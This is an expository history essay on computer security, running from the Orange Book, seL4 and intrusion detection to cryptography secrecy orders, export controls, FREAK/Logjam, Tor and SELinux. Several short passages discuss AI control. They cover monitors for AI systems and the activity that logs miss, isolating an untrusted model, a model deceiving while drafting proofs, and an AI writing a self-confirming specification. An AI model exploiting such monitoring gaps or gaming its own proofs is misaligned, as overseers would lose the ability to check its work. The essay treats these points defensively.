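
In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that defence needs had pulled security research towards confidentiality and away from integrity, the prevention of improper changes. Integrity matters more to a bank, because a clerk who changes a customer's balance without permission does more harm than one who only looks at it. Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

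Clark and Wilson based their alternative on ordinary accounting practice. Staff may change important data only through approved programs, which they called well-formed transactions. A payment program, for example, must take from one account exactly what it adds to another. Separation of duties means the person who enters a payment cannot also approve it, and an audit trail records who did what. A Clark-Wilson system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data, whereas Bell-LaPadula compares two labels.

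The military had considered integrity, which MITRE modelled in the early 1970s, but it cared more about preventing leaks. This priority affected everyone else considerably, because by 1987 confidentiality had a mathematical model, a set of proof tools and a government certificate, all more developed than their equivalents for integrity.

### The Orange Book

The certificate came from a change of strategy. The Air Force's programme lost its funding in 1976, and Stephen Walker, who had run computer security research at DARPA, moved to the Pentagon in 1978. He came to think that the government should stop commissioning secure computers and instead grade the ones companies were already selling. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, could not establish exactly what changed Walker's mind, but computer makers certainly preferred being graded to being told what to build.

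Walker wanted an open process, housed at first at the civilian National Bureau of Standards. In August 1980 he took the idea to Bobby Inman, the NSA director who had denied the DES tampering charges the year before. Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Then he offered to host the centre at the NSA, on terms he had already settled privately with Walker's boss. The centre opened there in 1981, and in August 1983 it published the Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria.

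The requirements in the table are cumulative. The last column counts the evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, and some products had several.

| Class | Main addition at this class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
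| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Proof, using an approved tool, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Four evaluations out of 76, or about 5 percent, reached the top class.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or design meets a precise specification. At A1, a vendor had to prove that the system's detailed design obeyed the security model, but not that the program matched the design. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created one of the leading theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, thought it sensible. He argued that proving code correct was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had finished a complete proof, the vendor would be selling a version three or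 four releases newer. Neumann had the better argument about where to look for mistakes first, but a buyer could easily assume that "verified design" covered more than the evaluators had checked.

An early draft had included a class A2, which required proof down to the program's source code. It was moved to a speculative section because nobody could do such proofs at a useful scale. One of the few early projects to finish a code proof used Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas, and verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that fewer than 200 people had the skills.

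Even the design proofs were hard. The evaluation centre endorsed three sets of tools: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology and the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. SCOMP's verifiers found the tools slow and often had to finish the analysis by hand. Endorsement also required developers to convert their tools to run on Multics, the time-sharing system that the centre used, just as other researchers were moving to stand-alone machines. The endorsed tools then came under export controls. Walker, who had championed the funding, later complained that the NSA was killing the technology it should have promoted.

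### Why Digital cancelled its secure kernel

SCOMP received the first A1 rating in 1985. The next A1 rating that MacKenzie and Pottinger describe went to Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, in 1991. Blacker's evaluation took five years, and delays like this meant a product could be obsolete before it was certified.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning its VAX security kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The developers worked in a locked laboratory and kept the development machine in a second locked room inside it, disconnected from the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. It did well in outside trials that began in late 1989, and its developers were confident that it could reach an A1 security rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling a copy.

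The hardware underneath was by then slow and expensive. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Many customers had replaced shared machines with individual workstations, and export controls would have complicated sales even to close NATO allies. Lipner, the manager who cancelled the project, had also sat on the Anderson panel in 1972. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was better business than "living with an unprofitable offering", though some of his colleagues believed there were enough buyers.

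Lipner was not a neutral judge of his own decision, but other companies' experience supports him. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When it considered A1 for a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company dropped the formal work. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to Walker's consulting firm.

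Government buyers were a large part of the reason the market for secure products stayed small. They wrote strong security requirements into their requests for proposals, then waived them because less secure products were cheaper and newer. The small market pushed up prices, which shrank the market further. In the early 1960s the military had bought nearly every microchip made, so its purchases could support a new industry. By the 1980s it was only one of many customers for computers.

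The evaluation centre's staff had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings, but the government settled for C2. A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", directed agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and most major vendors complied. Passwords tied to individuals, file permissions and audit logs became normal features of commercial operating systems, though Lipner concedes that this might have happened anyway.

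Overall, he judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because it drew researchers and vendors into work that customers never used. Evaluated products also did no better than others when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s. Schaefer, who contributed to the book, writes in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria applied to stand-alone computers, which made them outdated once the world had moved to networks. In 2014 the American successor scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because their benefit was judged not to justify the cost.

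### Watching for bad behaviour

Defence agencies also paid for software to detect signs of a break-in, a cheaper approach that could be used even if nobody could prove that a system would keep intruders out.

Computers already kept audit trails, but security officers had no practical way to read them. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, written for a government client in 1980, Anderson proposed that software should pick out the unusual entries. An intruder using a stolen password would probably log in at odd hours, open unfamiliar files or read far more than the real owner did. Anderson was less hopeful about catching legitimate users who misused their access, because their behaviour might look normal, and least hopeful about catching anyone skilled enough to work below the level at which the system kept its logs. *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, an archive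 of the field's founding documents, lists the 1980 report alongside his 1972 study.

Dorothy Denning turned this into a general model at SRI in the mid-1980s, with funding from the US Navy and the National Science Foundation. It became the basis of SRI's Intrusion Detection Expert System, or IDES. The system builds a statistical profile of each user. In the simplest version, it takes some measure, such as the number of files a person opens in a session, and calculates the mean *m* and the standard deviation *σ* from past sessions. It raises an alarm when a new value falls outside

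*m* ± *dσ*

where *d* is a number that the security officer chooses. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that for a stable pattern of behaviour no more than 1/*d*² of values fall outside that range. With *d* = 4 the limit is one in 16. On a system with 1,000 sessions a day, that could still mean 62 false alarms a day from a single measure, although the real number would usually be much lower. Raising *d* cuts the false alarms and lets more intruders through.

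Unlike A1 systems, intrusion detection spread widely, because customers could add it to computers they already owned and it was as useful to banks as to air bases. In the 1990s former Air Force specialists founded WheelGroup to sell a network version, and the equipment maker Cisco bought the company in 1998. Today's monitors for AI systems descend from this work. They can analyse far more than file counts, but their designers still have to balance false alarms against missed attacks and account for activity that the logs don't record.

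### seL4

In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, proved that the code of an operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification. The Orange Book had postponed this kind of proof, and it came from outside the American defence system.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does very little. It divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs, and checks that each program holds permission for whatever it tries to use. Everything else, including file storage and device drivers, runs outside it as ordinary software. That left about 8,700 lines of C, a common programming language, and 600 lines of assembly code, compared with the VAX kernel's 50,000 statements. European governments had criticised the Orange Book for tying high assurance to elaborate features, which ruled out simple systems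 with very strong proofs. seL4 was the kind of system they had in mind.

The team wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved, through an intermediate design, that the C code can do only what the specification allows. A program called Isabelle checked each step. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. It took around 20 person-years, of which about 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken a little over two person-years.

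Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines comes to about two lines per working day, and eleven person-years to about three. Despite better tools, verifiers were not much faster per line than they had been with Gypsy a quarter of a century earlier, although the NICTA team completed a much harder proof on a real, fast kernel. Such figures explain why formal methods had a reputation for taking far too long and "requiring a PhD in computer science and mathematics", as Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* recounts.

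The team later proved that a correctly configured seL4 system keeps information from flowing where it should not. Their proof used a definition of security derived from noninterference, which two SRI researchers had proposed in 1982 as an alternative to Bell-LaPadula. Roughly, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. The proof covers many of the storage channels that had troubled designers in the 1970s, but not timing channels, in which one program signals to another by speeding up or slowing down the machine.

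In July 2014 NICTA and General Dynamics, an American defence contractor that had acquired rights to the seL4 kernel, released the kernel and its proofs as open source. This let anyone inspect, use and modify a system with stronger assurance than A1 had required. In the 1980s, export controls had restricted even the tools for producing such proofs.

### The helicopter test

DARPA had meanwhile started to use seL4. The agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, ran for four and a half years from 2012 and aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. Its first manager, Kathleen Fisher, told Big Think that engineers build a thin base of verified code and run ordinary software on top of it. They prove that the ordinary software cannot affect the rest of the system, so, in her words, "it doesn't matter what it does".

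The best-known test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team, the modern name for a tiger team, six weeks with the helicopter's computers and control of one part of the system from the start. The attackers tried to reach the flight controls from that part and failed.

By the Anderson panel's reasoning, a failed attack shows very little on its own. The failed attack on the HACMS helicopter is more persuasive because the proof gives a reason to expect the next team to fail too, although it covered only some of the helicopter's software. HACMS showed that a small verified core can contain the damage from a large unverified system, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run an untrusted AI model on a military computer. Isolation works well for a model that analyses camera images in its own compartment, but it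 helps much less if the model flies the helicopter, because the dangerous commands then travel along a channel that the designers opened on purpose.

CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, cites HACMS as a demonstration that formal methods can secure real military systems, but the armed services have been slow to adopt these methods. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* urges the Army to take up tools from several later DARPA programmes. CASE helps engineers design systems to resist cyberattack from the start, SafeDocs checks the data entering and leaving a system, and V-SPELLS helps modernise large, old codebases. A newer programme, PROVERS, is meant to let engineers use formal methods without specialist training, and ANSR applies assurance to AI. The article also encourages readers to help steer the new programmes, which suggests that DARPA still cannot count on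 a customer for its tools.

Civilian buyers may now matter more than defence buyers. Amazon uses automated proof to check parts of its cloud computing service. Byron Cook, who has led much of that work, discussed what AI could do for formal methods with Fisher on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. A cloud company can spread the cost of a proof over millions of customers, whereas Honeywell had fewer than 30.

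### Proofs written by AI

The cost of producing formal proofs is now falling. By 2026 AI systems could write long proofs in days or weeks that would have taken specialists years. Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, from a consultancy that sells such work to the government, describes the usual method, in which a language model drafts a proof and a formal tool checks it. Mistakes or even deception by the model do little harm, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Engineers still have to trust the checker, but it is far smaller than the model and stays the same from one proof to the next.

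Using AI to write proofs removes the obstacle that kept code proof out of the Orange Book. seL4 and its own proof took roughly 13 person-years, about 11 of them for the proof. If AI did nine-tenths of the proof work, the total would fall to a little over three person-years. This would also address Neumann's complaint about vendors who had moved on to a newer version, because an AI system could repair the proof after each change to the code and an evaluator could then check the new release in hours.

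Some of the assumptions behind a proof will remain expensive to verify. The newsletter Computer Things lists the usual worries: the compiler and operating system may be unverified, and a factory may have planted a backdoor in the hardware. It suggests that only the richest countries could verify the whole chain. Defence ministries are among the few customers with both the money and a reason to try.

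The harder problem is choosing what to prove. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the statement of a theorem before anyone looks for a proof, but in security the statement itself is often wrong. McLean (1987), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, observed that proofs about security are no harder than other proofs, but that the concept of security is harder to pin down. He had already made the point with System Z, an imaginary computer that responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest security level and then granting the request. At each step, nobody reads a file above their level or writes to one below it, so McLean argued that System Z counts as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem. Specialists dispute whether this refutes the model or misuses it, but better proofs would not have settled the question.

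Practical projects also had trouble with specifications. Blacker's developers wrote and proved theirs about three times on average before they got the level of detail right. In an earlier project at the same company, programmers changed the code without updating the design, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the finished program. A proof against such a specification shows mainly that the program matches a description of itself, not that it does what its designers intended. An AI system that writes the code, the specification and the proof could repeat this mistake very quickly, and the proof checker would accept every step.

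The specifications that engineers can write today for AI control tools mostly concern access, such as which files a model may open and which commands it may send. These resemble the rules that Bell and LaPadula wrote for the Air Force, and it is worth proving that a system meets them. Nobody has yet written a comparable definition of a misleading answer or a harmful plan.

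## What did secrecy and export rules do to cryptography research?

The export controls that held back A1 proof tools in the 1980s had applied to cryptography for longer and did more damage there. An intelligence agency could classify whatever its own staff discovered, but it could not normally classify private research. The NSA therefore relied on patent law, arms-export rules and persuasion to limit the spread of outsiders' cryptographic ideas.

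### Secrecy inside GCHQ

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An army therefore had to print keys, guard them and send them by courier to every unit.

James Ellis, who worked on codes at GCHQ, began to doubt that secure communication required a shared secret after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In that scheme, the listener adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker for anyone tapping it, and then subtracts the noise from what he receives. The speaker needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a classified report arguing that encryption could work in a similar way. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls his construction, which used enormous tables, "thoroughly impractical".

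Two younger colleagues found practical methods. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA, the system that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published in 1977. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product of two large prime numbers, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a way to agree on a key over an open line, very close to the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1976. It works like this, with numbers far too small for real use:

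1. Everyone knows a prime number *p* and another number *g*. Here *p* = 23 and *g* = 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She sends Bob the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 7. He sends Alice the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17.
4. Alice raises 17 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 7, and both take the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 12, which becomes their key.

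An eavesdropper sees 8 and 17 but needs one of the secret numbers to compute 12. If *p* is hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find either secret number on an ordinary computer.

GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, when it began releasing six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

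The 27 years of secrecy harmed the public less than their length might suggest, because academics found the ideas for themselves, nearly seven years after Ellis had his insight and less than four years after Cocks devised his method. The inventors lost more, since Stanford and MIT took out the American patents and Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ published his work. GCHQ probably lost something too. Its handful of mathematicians, writing for one another, seem to have missed one of the most valuable uses of their discovery, the digital signatures that now prove a website or a software update is genuine. Diffie and Hellman saw that public keys could produce these signatures, whereas GCHQ's released papers are about keeping messages secret.

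### Secrecy orders

American universities patented public-key cryptography without trouble, but other inventors of the period had difficulty. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can block a patent by declaring that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The commissioner of the Patent Office "must issue" a secrecy order in these circumstances, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor may not then describe the invention to anyone without permission, even if the government contributed nothing to it. In 1978 the penalty for unauthorised disclosure was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

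Congress had first allowed such orders in 1917 as a wartime measure. The 1951 Act extended them into peacetime but limited each one to a year unless the agency renewed it. This limit had no effect for most of the Cold War, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Orders did not need renewing during a national emergency, and the one President Truman declared in December 1950 lasted until the late 1970s. The NSA was still sponsoring orders on three patent applications from 1933 and 1936.

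No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had the right to ask for compensation, but the committee called this right "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the military had requested. The department had rejected ten of the claims.

Most secrecy orders go to people who expect them. In fiscal year 1979, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications put under orders, 200 already carried classification markings because they came from government laboratories or contractors, while the inventors behind the other 43 had much less warning.

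George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed an encryption device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic research. A university foundation applied for a patent on the device. On 21 April 1978, without warning, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order gave no reason or end date.

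Davida could not have fully complied with the order. He first heard of it by telephone while several students listened in his office. He was also supposed to name everyone to whom he had given his technical report, but his department had been sending it to anyone who asked. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

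Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed a mid-level employee and pointed out that the agency would not have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal. That was a fair defence of the NSA's respect for academic freedom, but it undermined the case for the order. If the device was dangerous, publication would have been worse than a patent application, which the Patent Office kept confidential until it granted the patent.

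Inman could not blame a subordinate for the other order that April, which concerned the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. William Raike, a mathematician at the Naval Postgraduate School, had invented it with associates in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai. It cost about $100, far less than its competitors. Time magazine reported that the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, both of which they refused.

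The agency's experts disagreed about the device. According to an internal NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protected US communications wanted a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order that October after Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later said the affair had given the product excellent publicity.

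He then required a board of senior staff to approve any new request. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Other agencies were slower to change. In 1986 Shamir and colleagues applied for a patent on a new electronic signature method, and the Patent Office imposed an order at the Army's request. According to *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book on computing, the order came too late to keep the idea secret.

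The secrecy system as a whole has kept growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives these figures from the Patent Office:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

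The video *Your patent sucks* puts the total number of secrecy orders for 2025 at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors. Cryptography can account for few of the recent orders, since of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, the NSA requested only two and the Navy requested more than half.

Inventors still cannot look up which subjects might draw a secrecy order, because the list that patent examiners use is classified. The latest version that Nestor (2026) could read for *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* is from 1971, and it includes inflatable boats and solar generators. Companies that build AI models face a similar difficulty when the government uses classified benchmarks to decide how to treat them. Nestor also argues that secrecy orders have become less effective since 2013, when a change in patent law gave inventors more freedom to disclose their work before filing,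 so an order may now arrive after the invention is public.

### Asking to see papers first

The patent system gave the NSA no power over mathematicians who only wanted to publish. Hellman had tried to avoid sensitive subjects, but according to Stanford Magazine, NSA staff would not tell him which subjects those were. He asked Stanford's lawyers whether publishing could break the law, and they concluded that it would not in itself be illegal.

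In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting papers at its upcoming cryptography symposium might violate arms-export laws. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them legally.

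The Justice Department privately advised the White House in 1978 that using the export rules to license the publication of private cryptographic research was unconstitutional. NSA director Bobby Inman wanted a new law, which Congress did not pass. He told the journal *Science* that year that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment it is created.

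Research grants also gave the NSA influence over cryptography research. The NSF had agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, and in August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results. "It's a very frightening collusion between agencies", he told *Science*. The NSF did fund him that December, but required him to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated milder ones.

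The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had by then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

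*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the group's 1981 scheme, which was voluntary. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed cuts and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

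By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. This suggests that the scheme did little harm to research, but also little for security, since the agency had concerns about so few papers. NSA officials worried more that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, which a voluntary scheme could not prevent.

Davida's fear did not come true, and the scheme faded, probably because the field became too large and international for it. Wallerstein had described a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Regular international conferences on cryptography began in the early 1980s, and the NSA had little influence over authors in Israel, Belgium or Japan.

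An incident in 1989 showed how weak the arrangement had become. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had designed two new ciphers, and the company agreed not to publish his paper after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer who later co-founded EFF, got a copy from an outside reviewer and posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

### Encryption as a munition

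Export controls lasted much longer and affected far more people. US law put most encryption on the same munitions list as missiles and tanks, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The rules also covered "technical data" about items on the list. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had applied this restriction to research presented at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners in the audience might learn technical data.

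From 1992 a software company could get quick approval to export a mass-market product if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than a 56-bit DES key. A machine as fast as the one EFF built in 1998 could try them all in about 12 seconds. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the encryption on a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days without special hardware, using idle computers at his own and neighbouring institutions.

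Netscape made a browser with 128-bit encryption for North America and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version too, because they could download it without proving where they lived. The export rules therefore weakened Americans' protection as well, as US firms had warned.

The rules also led officials to draw strange distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The government reasoned that a computer could use the disk directly, while someone would have to type in or scan the code from the book.

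Daniel Bernstein challenged this reasoning. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence to publish them, and in 1995 he sued with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, the courts had to decide whether source code is speech or a device. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. Bernstein replied that cryptographers use code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. If he was right, the licensing system was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which US courts almost never allow. The trial judge agreed with him, and two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel did too in May 1999. They objected particularly that officials could refuse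 a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a court.

Bernstein's case has less legal force than people suggest when they cite it as having established that code is speech. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. A different appeals court did hold in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining restrictions against him.

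The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Anyone could also post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. The court cases probably helped, and so did pressure from software companies, which were losing sales to foreign rivals without such limits.

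### The weak keys left behind

Website operators kept the export-grade methods switched on so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and many never switched them off. In March 2015 a team that included Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, the French computer science institute, announced an attack called FREAK. Export rules had limited RSA keys to 512 bits, and the attack brings these keys back into use:

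1. A browser contacts a secure website and asks for normal RSA encryption. An attacker on the network changes the request to one for export-grade RSA.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit key.
3. A bug in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, makes them accept the weak key even though they never asked for it.
4. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its two primes and uses them to read the session.

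The last step took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could do this work in advance. Internet scans found that 36.7 percent of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates would provide a 512-bit key, as would 9.6 percent of the million most popular websites. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

Two months later David Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues announced Logjam, which does the same to Diffie and Hellman's method. The flaw is in the protocol that browsers and websites share, so the attack needs no browser bug. Of the million most popular sites, 8.4 percent were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime, *p*. Most of the work of breaking a key exchange depends only on *p*. After a week of computing on that prime, the team needed about a minute to break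 each connection that used it.

An attacker needs to get between the browser and the website, for instance by controlling a Wi-Fi network, so neither attack suits a casual thief. But the policy still put people at risk in 2015, including US citizens, 15 years after the US government had abandoned it.

### What the agencies stood to lose

The NSA gave the House Committee on Government Operations two reasons for restricting civilian cryptography. Foreign governments might learn from published research that their codes were weak and replace them, and the United States would lose intelligence. Researchers might also stumble on principles that the United States used in its own codes, which would help an enemy attack them. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that some of the equipment that used these codes dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing machines to last until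 2030.

The worry about American codes has aged badly. The US government now protects its own secrets with AES, a published cipher.

The worry about lost intelligence was better founded. Some targets surely switched to stronger codes, though outsiders cannot measure the loss because the agencies classify what they could read. But a foreign government with competent engineers could build DES from the published standard, and hundreds of foreign products already contained it. Export controls mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. That group included some intelligence targets, but also banks, businesses and most of the public. Wallerstein had warned that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with commercial data, and that too much secrecy about encryption would make this easier.

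In an interview quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), Inman later said that he should have worried less about damage to intelligence collection and instead asked the researchers how quickly they could make their systems available.

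## When have security agencies shared protective technology openly?

Security agencies sometimes give technology away out of self-interest. A civilian research centre and a contractor released seL4 in 2014, but the US Navy and the NSA have also published important tools, expecting to gain something each time. The locks on nuclear weapons are a harder case, because the countries that might have used American help included the Soviet Union and China.

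### Tor

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the addresses of the two computers exchanging it. In 1995 David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson of the US Naval Research Laboratory began looking for a way to hide who was talking to whom, even from someone monitoring the network, according to the Tor Project, which now maintains the resulting software.

Syverson's *A Peel of Onion* gives the example of Alice, a Navy petty officer who is temporarily in a country called Repressia. Her training warns her not to wear or carry anything that would make her a target, but this will not help much if the local internet provider sees her laptop connecting to a Navy server.

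The laboratory's answer was onion routing, which passes traffic through several computers, called relays, and encrypts it once for each. Tor, the version in use today, normally uses three:

1. Alice's software picks three relays from a public list and agrees on a separate key with each.
2. It encrypts her request with the third relay's key, then the second's, then the first's, so that the layers nest like those of an onion.
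3. The first relay removes the outer layer. It knows Alice's address and the second relay's, but not where the request is going.
4. The second relay removes the next layer. It knows only the relays on either side of it.
5. The third relay removes the last layer and passes the request to the website. It knows which website Alice wants but not who she is.

If the Navy had kept this network to itself, Repressia's government could not have traced Alice's request, but it would have known she was an agent, because everyone connecting to the relays would have worked for the United States. The website's operator would have known too, since the request would have arrived from a Navy relay. If 100 agents share the network with two million other people who use it equally often, only about one connection in 20,000 belongs to an agent.

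People outside the government also have to trust the network, and many would avoid relays that the US government alone controlled. Goldschlag, Reed and Syverson therefore wanted several independent organisations to run the relays, so that no single relay could expose a user or bring down the network. In *Privacy Spooks*, Levine quotes Reed as saying that the inventors knew dissidents, criminals and file sharers would use it too. The network wasn't built for these users, but they would give the government "more cover traffic". Reed once told a senior officer this, and the officer was displeased.

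*Onion Routing and Tor* (2016) dates Tor's free, open-source release to 2004. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson designed Tor to keep delays short. Older systems called mixes collect messages and forward them in random order, which hides their timing but makes web browsing very slow. On Tor, someone who can watch both ends of a connection may be able to match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. The designers accepted this weakness partly because a faster network would attract more users to hide among.

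Other parts of the government paid a price. In 2013 the *Guardian* published an NSA presentation, from Snowden's documents, with the title "Tor Stinks".

### SELinux

The NSA published SELinux, a set of security features for the Linux operating system, because its own customers bought the same computers as everyone else and it wanted those computers to be safer.

Like products in the Orange Book's top classes, the "trusted" versions of Unix that agencies ordered for classified work were expensive because they had few buyers, according to Red Hat, a Linux company. The NSA decided to put one important feature, mandatory access control, into a system that already had many users.

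On ordinary Linux, the owner of a file decides who may use it, and a program can generally do whatever the person running it can do. The administrator's account, called root, can do almost anything. Under mandatory access control, the kernel enforces a central policy that users and their programs cannot override. Bell and LaPadula's rules are one such policy. SELinux relies mainly on another, type enforcement, which labels every program and file and lists what each kind of program may do to each kind of file. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug to take over a web server:

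1. The attacker orders the server to open the system's password file.
2. The kernel checks the labels. The policy lets web servers read web pages, but contains no rule that lets them read password files.
3. The kernel refuses, even if the server is running as root.

The attacker can still damage whatever the server had permission to change, but the rest of the machine is much safer.

The NSA and its contractors had already built this mechanism into several research systems that few people used. On 22 December 2000, Loscocco offered Linux developers a prototype of SELinux in *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site* (2000). The NSA's *National Security Agency Shares Security Enhancements to LINUX* (2001) stated the aim of eventually including it in Linux itself. In April 2001, the agency gave a contractor $1.2 million for two more years of work, Hall reported in *NSA Grants $1.2 Million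 Contract to Continue Work* (2001). SELinux became part of the standard Linux kernel in 2003, and Google later adopted it for Android phones.

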